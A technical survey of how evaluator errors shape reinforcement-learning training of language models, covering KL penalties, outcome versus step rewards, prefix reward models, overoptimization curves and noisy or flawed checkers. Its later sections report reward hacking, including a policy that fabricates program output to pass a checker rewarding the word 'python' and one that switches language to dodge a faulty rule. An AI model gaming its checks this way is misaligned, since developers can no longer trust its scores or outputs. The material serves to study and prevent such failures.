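If there is no upper limit on an evaluator's errors, a KL penalty can fail however strong it is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the evaluator's score as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the starting policy, the probability that it exceeds a threshold T falls more slowly than any exponential function of T. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but their true reward is no better than the starting model's.

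If the chance of an error above T is 1/T², errors above a million occur once in 10^12 responses. A policy could write like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick a response with an error above a million. Its average score would rise by at least 1,000 points from the errors alone. Those responses would be about a billion times more likely than under the starting model, but they would make up only a thousandth of the policy's output, so the KL divergence would be about 0.001 × ln(10^9), or 0.02. Even with λ at 100, the penalty would be only 2 points. Raising the threshold would increase the score and reduce the divergence at the same time, if the policy used the extreme responses correspondingly less often.

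This doesn't work if the probability of large errors falls exponentially. When the chance of an error above T is e^(−T), a policy that picks errors above 1,000 for a thousandth of its responses gains about 1 point, but its KL divergence is also about 1. Raising the threshold doesn't improve the ratio of gain to KL divergence, so with a large enough λ, the KL penalty exceeds the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors.

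The independence assumption excludes evaluators that make their largest mistakes on bad responses, which is what happens when a policy finds an exploit. Light-tailed errors alone are therefore limited reassurance. Pass/fail checkers, judges that score from 0 to 10, and reward models with capped outputs can't have heavy-tailed errors, because their scores have a fixed maximum. A cap rules out the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but a bad response can still receive the highest score.

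## Mathematical results on when to evaluate

The results so far assume that the evaluator scores a finished response. Developers can also score unfinished responses, usually to find out which step earned or lost the reward. The mathematical results only partly support doing this. Averaged over enough samples, final scores give each token the right credit, provided they measure everything the designers care about. Scores on unfinished responses can do the same with fewer samples, but only if they predict the final reward well, and the usual way of training a reward model doesn't ensure this.

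### Token credit from a final score

Suppose each token of a response has its own true reward, which nobody can observe, and the evaluator reports only the total, R. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves the trajectory policy gradient theorem, which states that R is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the hidden token rewards would have produced. Unbiased estimates are right on average, although any single one may be far off.

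If the token rewards were known, the multiplier for token t would be the expected sum of rewards from that token onward, since the choice of token can't affect rewards already earned. Now add those earlier rewards to the multiplier anyway. They depend only on the prefix, so they are the same whichever token comes next, and they cancel on average for the same reason a baseline does. The multiplier has become the expected total reward of a response that begins with these t tokens, and the individual token rewards have dropped out:

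gradient = average over sampled responses of the sum over t of E[R | first t tokens] · ∇ log π(token t | prefix)

A response that the policy has just written is one sample of how its first t tokens might continue, so its score is an unbiased estimate of E[R | first t tokens] for every t. Giving every token the same multiplier therefore produces the same average update as perfect knowledge of the token rewards would.

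The theorem requires R to equal the sum of the token rewards (or a discounted sum, in which later tokens count for less). This condition fails if the designers want every step of a proof to be sound but the checker tests only the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel out then gets full marks, and more sampling won't reveal the errors. An evaluator could fix this without scoring early by reading the finished proof, counting the unsound steps and subtracting a penalty from the final score. He et al. likewise suggest combining answer correctness, step correctness and formatting into one number for the whole response.

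The theorem therefore concerns how rewards reach the policy, not what they measure. When step scores improve training in an experiment, the gain may come from finer credit assignment or from additional information, as He and colleagues point out about methods that add token-level rewards.

The proof applies to the plain gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But that division scales every token in a response by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the argument about credit within the response.

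### The noise that averaging hides

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. Suppose a response has 20 steps, and at each one the policy independently chooses, with equal probability, between a good option worth +1 and a bad option worth −1. The evaluator returns only the sum. The average sum is 0, so the estimated advantage of every step is the sum itself. This sum consists of the step's own +1 or −1 plus the total of the other 19 steps, which has a standard deviation of 4.4.

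A good choice therefore gets a positive update in only half of the responses that contain it, a negative update in 32%, and a zero update in 18%. It takes about 19 responses for the noise in a step's average update to become as small as the update itself. If the evaluator reported each step's reward separately, one response would be enough.

In a second theorem, He and colleagues derive a multiplier that removes this noise:

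credit for token t = E[R | first t tokens] − E[R | first t − 1 tokens]

In the example, this value is exactly +1 for a good choice and −1 for a bad one. The subtracted term is described as a near-optimal baseline because the derivation simplifies the relation between the score and the gradient.

The expectations are hard to compute. Sampling eight continuations from every prefix of a 1,000-token response would take about four million tokens. TRePO, an algorithm that He and colleagues propose, samples from a few prefixes and interpolates between them. With ten evenly spaced prefixes, this takes about 40,000 tokens. But generating 40 more complete responses would take the same number of tokens and would also reduce the noise, so the theorem doesn't establish which is the better use of compute.

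PPO's critic predicts these expectations instead of sampling them, which can bias the update while its predictions are still poor. He and colleagues conjecture from the formulas that PPO and TRePO will do better than GRPO if developers can train the critic well or have enough compute for the sampling, but they have not proved it.

### Learning from outcomes with a fixed dataset

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies how much data a learner needs if it sees only total rewards. The learner starts with a fixed dataset of sequences, each with H steps and one total reward. It uses half of the data to fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the function whose summed rewards best match the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in step rewards for the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

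The main theorem limits the error in a policy's expected reward when the learner calculates it from the fitted function. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

where N is the number of sequences, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coefficient C describes coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

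Totals contain enough information about step rewards for a learner to choose well, even though an error of +1 on one step can cancel an error of −1 on another. The proof relies on different sequences passing through the same state. Suppose two openings lead to the same state, and two endings are possible from there. The first opening gives totals of 5 and 7 with the two endings, and the second gives 6 and 8. However the learner divides these totals among the steps, the second ending must be worth 2 more than the first, and the second opening 1 more than the first. Those differences are all the learner needs. Jia and colleagues prove a general version, in which small errors in the totals force the errors before and after any frequently visited state to be nearly constant.

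"Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?" concludes that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon H is the number of steps in the task. To keep the error fixed, the bound requires the number of training examples to grow as H³, which is 8,000 for a 20-step task. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be far lower. Even so, the theorem rules out only an exponential increase in the data needed when using outcomes, and a smaller increase could still matter to a developer with a labeling budget.

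The result is also less informative for language models than for settings such as board games, where it is surprising because different moves can lead to the same position. When a language model writes token by token, the state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states then means covering whole responses. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each of 200 tokens in some response, C is at least 190 million. The theorem still holds, but the standard guarantees for learning from step rewards contain the same coefficient, so the equivalence has little practical meaning.

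Extending the result to preference data multiplies the error bound by a further V · e^(2V), where total rewards range from 0 to V. This factor arises because raters almost always choose a response that is much better than the alternative, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. These bounds do not cover computing time or data that the policy generates during training, which Jia and colleagues leave for future work. The researchers suggest that any advantage of step labels in practice is probably due to the limits of current algorithms.

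### A claimed gap of n / ln n

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), compares two ways to train a verifier, a model that judges whether an n-step chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Outcome supervision labels only the final answer in each training example, while process supervision labels every step. According to Guo's theorem, outcome supervision needs more examples than process supervision to reach the same error, by a factor that grows as n / ln n.

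The argument uses n hypothetical models that are equally likely to reach the right answer, each with a higher error rate at a different step. Step labels show directly where a model is weak. With labels on only the final answers, the learner has to search for the weak step by comparing many problems. Guo argues that the final answers provide about ln n bits of information, which shrinks the search from n places to n / ln n.

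The gap exists only if some of the models under study produce the same distribution of final answers through different reasoning. Guo calls this condition chain non-redundancy and expects most practical model classes to satisfy it.

The theorem's printed bounds don't establish the gap between process and outcome supervision. With n steps, T examples and a complexity constant d, the error under process supervision is at most d · n · ln(T/n) / T, and the error under outcome supervision is at least d · n · ln(T) / T. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, these bounds differ by a factor of only 1.5. Guo writes in the proof sketch that combining the bounds gives n / ln n, but they don't give that result, so the claim depends on the separate argument about the hidden weak step.

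The 6.7-fold saving for 20-step chains, which the thesis also describes as measured, is calculated from the formula as 20 / ln 20, with its unknown constant set to 1. The measured ratio is 4.8 ± 0.3, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems where the average chain had 14.3 steps. The formula gives 5.4 for that length, or about 4.1 after a correction for errors in the step labels. The measurement therefore supports a roughly fivefold saving in this setting but doesn't confirm how the saving grows with length, because a ratio of n / 3 for chains of n steps would fit it just as well.

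Guo's gap does not contradict Jia and colleagues' result. Their equivalence allows any polynomial factor in the number of steps, and Guo's gap of n / ln n grows more slowly than n. The tasks also differ, since Jia and colleagues' learner produces a policy from data with good coverage, while Guo's produces a verifier.

Needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily make process supervision cheaper. Each 20-step example needs 20 labels, so with 6.7 times fewer examples a developer would still need three times as many labels as with outcome supervision (ln n times as many for n-step examples). Step labels would then save money only if each cost less than a third as much as an outcome label, and outcome labels are often nearly free when a program can check the answer.

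Both theoretical comparisons concern how finely an evaluator scores a response, not how early. In either setting, an annotator could label every step after reading the finished response.

### Early rewards that preserve the best policy

If developers add rewards before the end of a response, they risk changing what the policy learns to do. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 point and every sound step earns 0.1. A response with 30 trivial but sound steps and a wrong answer scores 3, while a correct five-step solution scores 1.5.

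Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. Jia and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell for the general method. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number to each prefix, with Φ equal to 0 for finished responses. The reward for step t becomes

r(t) + Φ(prefix after step t) − Φ(prefix before step t)

When these rewards are summed over a whole response, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. All the totals shift equally, so the best policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. Padding a response with steps can't raise its total, because any reward gained from a promising prefix is subtracted by the end.

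Jia and colleagues prove a closely related result about process rewards. Each step's reward is its advantage under a reference policy, meaning the change the step makes to the expected final reward if the reference policy writes the rest. For any reference policy, the policy that maximizes these rewards also maximizes the original reward. Errors in estimating the advantages can accumulate over the steps, and they matter more when the data cover the new policy's choices poorly.

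The same isn't true of the expected final reward itself, called the Q-function when calculated after a particular action. Jia and colleagues construct a case where training on Q-values leads to a policy at least 1/3 worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a smaller example of the problem, a reference policy chooses between two opening steps with equal probability. Opening A always leads to a reward of 0.8. Opening B leads to a reward of 1 if the second step is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reference policy gets it right 20% of the time. The expected reward before the first step is therefore 0.5.

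| Response | Expected reward after step 1 | Reward after step 2 | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| B, with the right second step | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.5 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses A, because the sum counts A's good prospects twice, while a policy that maximizes the sum of advantages correctly chooses B. Many process reward models cause the same problem when training sums their predictions over steps, since developers often train them to predict the chance of a correct final answer. Using these predictions to choose among next steps from the same prefix is safer, because subtracting the prefix's value wouldn't change the order.

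### The ideal prefix score

If the goal is a high final reward, the natural score for a prefix is the expected final reward given that prefix. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) defines the score this way. For pass/fail tasks, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is the same quantity. An evaluator that gives ideal prefix scores is therefore a value function, like the critic in PPO.

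Consider a three-step solution that ends in a wrong answer. The expected final reward is 0.5 before the first step, 0.7 after it and 0.2 after the second. It is 0 at the end. The credit for each step is the change it causes:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The credits sum to −0.5, the final value minus the first. A final score with a baseline of 0.5 would give −0.5 to every step, including the helpful first one. But of the responses that begin with that step, 70% succeed and give it +0.5, while 30% fail and give it −0.5. Its average credit is therefore +0.2, as the trajectory policy gradient theorem requires. The prefix score provides this average immediately, without the variation between responses.

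These values depend on which model writes the rest of the solution. Suppose a stronger model often notices and repairs the mistake in step 2, making the four values 0.9, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. The same text then gets credits of +0.05, −0.10 and −0.85. Step 3 now receives most of the blame because it removed the last chance to repair the solution. Nikulkov notes that the expected reward doesn't measure a prefix's intrinsic quality. The expected reward also changes as the policy improves, so prefix scores that were accurate at the start of training can become outdated.

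The harm from an outdated or mistaken score depends on how the algorithm uses it. Suppose the evaluator gives the prefix after step 1 a score of 0.9 instead of 0.7. The credits become +0.4, −0.7 and −0.2, which still sum to −0.5. If the algorithm gives each step the sum of its own credit and all later ones, the score serves only as a baseline, so an error in it adds noise but no bias. If the algorithm instead gives each step only its own credit, step 1 gets twice the credit it deserves in every response that begins with it.

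PPO blends these two extremes with a parameter, called κ in the earlier account of its advantage formula and λ by He and colleagues. They report that developers typically set it between 0.9 and 0.95, so most of the weight stays on actual outcomes.

Prefix scores can also be unreliable because of how developers obtain their training labels. A common method is to sample N continuations from a prefix and record the share that reach the right answer. With N = 16, as in the dataset that Li and colleagues use, an estimate of a true value of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.11. If two prefixes have true values of 0.5 and 0.7, the difference between their independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.17, almost as large as the true credit of 0.2. Subtracting one estimated prefix value from another can leave mostly noise, even when each value looks reasonably accurate.

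Li and colleagues train their evaluator to predict a probability distribution over the prefix's true value instead of a single number. The training loss is lower for distributions that make the observed count of successes more likely. Two prefixes might both get a mean of 0.7, but with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.26, so an algorithm can rely less on the second score. The prediction is still specific to the model that wrote the sampled continuations.

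### Why an ordinary reward model may fail on prefixes

It would take less computation to give the prefix to a reward model already trained on finished responses, since it will produce a number for any text. Some methods for guiding generation do this at every token. They leave the language model's parameters unchanged and add a multiple of the reward model's score for each candidate token to that token's log-probability, which makes high-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

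Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. This is because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. Two reward models that agree on every finished response therefore have the same loss, even if one scores prefixes sensibly and the other scores them at random.

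In one example, a reward model gives 0 to every prefix and the correct score to the complete response. It fits the preference data perfectly. But if a developer uses it to guide generation, every candidate token before the last gets the same score, so the guidance has no effect until the last token.

By the theorem, scores for partial responses can be arbitrary, but they need not be. A neural network uses the same parameters for partial and complete text, so some of what it learns about finished responses may carry over to partial ones. However, the training loss doesn't require this, and high accuracy on finished responses is no evidence of it.

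Rashid and colleagues' own remedy is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes as well. They cut the chosen and rejected responses to the same length and label the chosen response's prefix as the better one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a full response continuing from one prefix beats one continuing from the other. These continuations come from the preference data, so the scores again depend on who wrote the rest of each response.

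The prefix more likely to win a comparison can have the lower expected reward. Suppose one prefix always leads to a final score of 5, while another leads to 20 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected score, 6 against 5, but wins only about 30% of comparisons. A model trained on such comparisons would prefer the first prefix, whereas a policy trained to maximize expected reward should prefer the second.

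### Two losses that make prefix scores predictive

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, trains a reward model to give each prefix of a response the expected score of the finished response. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses and adds two penalties, which require no new labels and no change to the network.

The lookahead loss is the sum, over all prefixes of a response, of

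(score of the prefix − score of the finished response)²

To see what this does, take one prefix and let Z be the final score, which varies with the continuation and has mean m. If the model gives the prefix a score of f, the expected penalty is

E[(Z − f)²] = E[(Z − m)²] + (m − f)²

The cross term disappears because Z − m averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on f, and the second is smallest when f = m. The best prefix score is therefore the expected final score.

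During this calculation, training treats the final score as a fixed target. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by moving the final score toward the prefix score, which would damage the judgment it is supposed to learn from the preference data.

The smoothness loss compares neighboring prefixes instead:

(score after token t − 1 − score after token t)²

Here, training treats the later score as fixed. By the same argument, the best score for each prefix is the expected score one token later. For the last prefix, this is the expected final score. For the prefix before it, this is the expected value of the last prefix's score, and so on back to the first prefix. Averaging over one token at a time gives the average over all continuations, so the best score for every prefix again equals the expected final score.

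If training adjusted both scores, it would pull each one toward the previous score as well as the next. A prefix with a previous score of 0.5 and an expected next score of 0.9 would get 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the scores would no longer be expectations.

The lookahead and smoothness losses correspond to the two standard ways of training a value function, Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning respectively. Monte Carlo learning uses complete outcomes as targets, which are noisy but don't depend on other predictions. Temporal-difference learning uses the next prediction as the target, which is less noisy but passes on that prediction's errors. Nikulkov combines the two losses with weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead. Both losses would be zero if the model gave every text the same score, so large weights can overwhelm the preference data. In one test, a lookahead weight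 of 1 without the smoothness loss reduced accuracy on finished responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

The derivation assumes that the model is trained on many continuations of each prefix. In a real preference dataset, almost every prefix longer than a few words appears only once. The training loss for such a prefix is lowest when its score matches the final score of the one response that contains it. The model can learn an expectation only by generalizing across similar prefixes, which the proof doesn't guarantee. Nikulkov finds that the scores only approximate expectations, with errors that shrink but don't vanish as the prefix gets longer. The scores are still far more informative than those of an ordinary reward model. For the largest model tested, accuracy halfway through a response rises from 60.1% to 88.9%.

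Also, the target is the reward model's own final score, not the true reward. If the model overrates a certain kind of finished response, the two losses train it to overrate prefixes that lead to such responses. A policy trained on those prefix scores would be rewarded for moving toward an overrated response before completing it.

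## Training experiments with evaluators of known error

The theorems establish the possible effects of an evaluator's errors on a policy, but not which of them occur in an ordinary training run. These effects are hard to measure when the target is human preference, because people can't rate every new batch of responses. Researchers therefore treat the scores of a reliable evaluator, such as a strong reward model or an exact checker, as the true reward, but train the policy on a worse evaluator's scores. They periodically score the policy's responses with the reliable evaluator too. Those scores don't affect training, so they show how much of the apparent improvement is real.

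For preferences, researchers usually train the worse evaluator on comparisons that the stand-in labeled. For pass/fail tasks, they can take an exact checker and change some of its verdicts, which lets them set the kind and frequency of error in advance.

### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made this design standard. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models using reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

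At first both scores rose. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues described how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-N sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α reflects how much true reward the policy gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. Under the second formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a distance of about 20 and the gain there is about 5 points. If β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to about 55 and the gain rises to about 11. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore allow much more optimization before the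 true reward starts to fall.

With larger reward models, true reward peaked higher and later, but it still peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted every reward model size, while β fell steadily as size increased. The widely used KL penalty had about the same effect in these runs as stopping early, since policies trained with it got no more true reward at a given distance from the starting model than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

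*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) gives the usual explanation for the shape of these curves. Early in training, responses that score well tend to be good. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

### The accuracy paradox

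Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write long answers to questions, using reward models of different accuracy. They reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies often came from moderately accurate reward models, although the curves seem to imply that a better reward model always produces a better policy. Razin and colleagues treat this as one of several signs that accuracy alone doesn't predict how good a policy will be, and they ran their own experiments to test whether reward variance explains it.

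The experiment used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, first trained to imitate example answers. Prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ArmoRM relabeled the preferences. The experiment compared five reward models that differed only in where their training responses came from. The policy supplied the response pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written.

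Razin and colleagues created an artificial sixth signal by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate evaluator with low reward variance. The seventh signal was ArmoRM itself. They put all seven on a common scale to make their variances comparable.

| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
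|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so low reward variance should do more harm than under GRPO. Each reward signal was used in three runs of six passes over the prompts. After the first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Variance predicted the score used for training even more closely than it predicted true reward, with a correlation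 of 0.98. This is what one would expect if variance sets the speed of optimization and accuracy determines how much of the gain in the training score is also a gain in true reward.

These correlations cover only six signals because they exclude the run on the true reward. A standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 is about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlations for accuracy also depend heavily on the squeezed signal. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation above 0.99, so those runs can't separate the two explanations. Only the squeezed signal, which is artificial, separates them. It shows that low variance can make an accurate evaluator less effective for training, but not how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

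The published rank correlations fit only one ordering of the six signals after the first pass. The reward model with 50% of its data from the policy produced the largest gain in true reward, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%. The squeezed true reward came fifth, ahead of the reward model trained only on other models' responses. The best signal therefore did reasonably well on variance and on accuracy for both sets of responses, but ranked first on none of the three.

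For the first couple of passes, training on the true reward itself was also slower than training on the best substitute. The true reward's variance was 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained reward models. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the substitutes and sometimes fell, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The reward models most likely to cause it were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but inaccurate on the policy's own, so a developer who checked only the last column of the table would have preferred them.

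Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. This helps reconcile the paradox with the earlier curves, because Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against distance from the starting model, and accuracy helps by that measure. But in a run with a fixed number of steps, a low-variance evaluator may move the model only a short distance, however accurate it is.

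### Different reward models for different policies

Razin and colleagues also tested their prediction that the best reward model depends on the policy, by training policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models. The reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a widely used test of pairwise accuracy. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied by policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one, even when the researchers measured accuracy on the policy's own responses.

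Variance alone does not identify the best reward model for training. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

### Random errors in pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail checker, researchers can set the error rates exactly. Rad and colleagues did this to test their prediction about Youden's index J, the pass rate of good responses minus the pass rate of bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped each one independently at chosen rates. After 1,410 steps they measured pass@1, the share of 594 held-out problems the policy solved on its first attempt. They ran each setting five times.

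The starting model solved 12.8% of the problems. The last column of the table shows the predictions of their theory's equation, assuming that every problem has this average success rate and that the learning rate is set to match the error-free run.

| J | Bad responses passed | Good responses failed | pass@1 after training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
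| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | 12.4% |

In every case, the sign of J predicted whether training improved or worsened the policy. An evaluator that rejected 70% of correct programs but never passed an incorrect one still improved the policy. The policy trained at J = 0 barely changed, which shows that the gains in the other runs came from the verdicts and not from a side effect of training.

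At J = 0.3, false passes did more damage than false failures. Rad and colleagues connect this to the final stage of training, but under their theory an evaluator with no false failures should do better in that stage, and it did worse here. The early stage explains the result better. When 87% of responses are bad, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.44 if the evaluator passes 70% of the bad ones, and 0.19 if it fails 70% of the good ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average push toward good responses starts out 2.3 times as strong with false failures. False failures might do more damage for a policy that already solves most of its problems.

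In the run at J = −0.1, the policy got worse, as predicted, but much faster than predicted. The equation predicts a loss of less than half a point, and the policy lost almost everything. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote longer responses as it got worse. The training software cut these off and scored them 0, which would have added false failures and lowered J further. If so, an evaluator just below the threshold can do much more harm than its measured error rates suggest.

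The experiment doesn't settle the "fate" part of the theory, that random errors leave the final result unchanged. Accuracy was still rising at every positive J when the runs ended, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where it would have leveled off. For a developer limited to 1,410 steps, using an evaluator with J = 0.7 meant losing more than a quarter of the possible gain.

### Errors in whole groups and in single responses

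Plesner and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and varied which verdicts were wrong together. They trained their main policy, Qwen3 8B, with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, sampling 16 responses per problem. Each problem came with three tests, and a response's score was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no properly marked block of code. They then used the correct tests to evaluate the policy on 90 other problems.

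One form of noise reversed every test result for a whole group of responses at once. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the policy trained without noise scored 0.890. Reversing between 5% and 20% of groups lowered this score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. The experiment can't rule out larger losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the small number of test problems. At 40% noise, the average best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817.

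Errors in single responses did more harm. The table gives the best score that each policy reached when 10% of the results were wrong.

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

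Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for both policies. Reversing all the rewards in a group only flips the sign of its advantages, while errors in single responses scramble the comparison within the group.

The difference is probably largest for problems that the policy has already mastered. If all 16 responses are correct, their advantages should all be zero, and they remain zero if the evaluator reverses every result. But if the evaluator has a 10% chance of reversing each result independently, it marks at least one response wrong in 81% of such groups. When it marks exactly one wrong, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 even though it is correct. As the policy improves, more of its updates come from these errors.

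With whole-group noise at 50%, the average best score rose from the starting model's 0.487 to 0.599, even though that noise should have left the policy with no information about which programs were correct. This was possible because the noise never affected the penalty for missing code blocks. Many early responses ran out of space before producing any code, so the policy could improve simply by finishing its responses. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this kind of improvement from better programming in any of their runs.

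A smaller test on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 without noise and to 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed. This test used a different training algorithm and one run per setting. The errors in all of these experiments were random, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent evaluator errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and introduced errors by adding simple rules to the checker. One rule passed any response that contained a certain word, whether or not the answer was right. Another passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. A third failed correct answers that used a common mathematical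 formatting mark. For comparison, they also trained the models with random checker errors.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, in line with Rad and colleagues' theory. The formatting rule had the same effect. The policy first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic from accurate verdicts. A policy can avoid the errors of a rule that wrongly fails responses if it can give the same answer in another form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, the policy answered in Chinese.

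Rules that wrongly passed responses had more serious effects. When a rule accepted near misses, the policy improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, almost every incorrect response was close enough to pass, so training had almost nothing left to reinforce. The policy's arithmetic stayed only approximately right because the rule required nothing more exact.

In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, when the checker passed any response containing a particular word, the effect on training depended on the word. Pass@1 reached 85.6% with an error-free checker and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

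The responses that Egashira and colleagues publish show why. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. In the published example, it gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637. Since these responses always passed, training made them more common and made the step-by-step calculations that had produced correct answers less common.

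The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of collapse. Egashira and colleagues observed complete collapse even when few early responses contained the trigger and the checker therefore passed very few wrong answers. They also compared a rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided rule made fewer errors but led to collapse, while the two-sided rule led only to a plateau. A plausible reason is that a policy with imprecise arithmetic passes most often under the two-sided rule when its answers are centered on the right one, but under the one-sided rule when they are shifted toward the accepted side.

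Gupta and Joshi report that the loss in pass@1 followed the product of two quantities. One is how often the policy produces the trigger at the start. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, roughly how much better responses do if they contain it. The policy didn't exploit a rule that rewarded the trigger only half the time, because the advantage was too small. Developers can estimate both quantities for a flaw they know about, but not for one they haven't noticed.

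Occasionally using an exact checker helped somewhat. When it was used every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Policies trained against language-model judges

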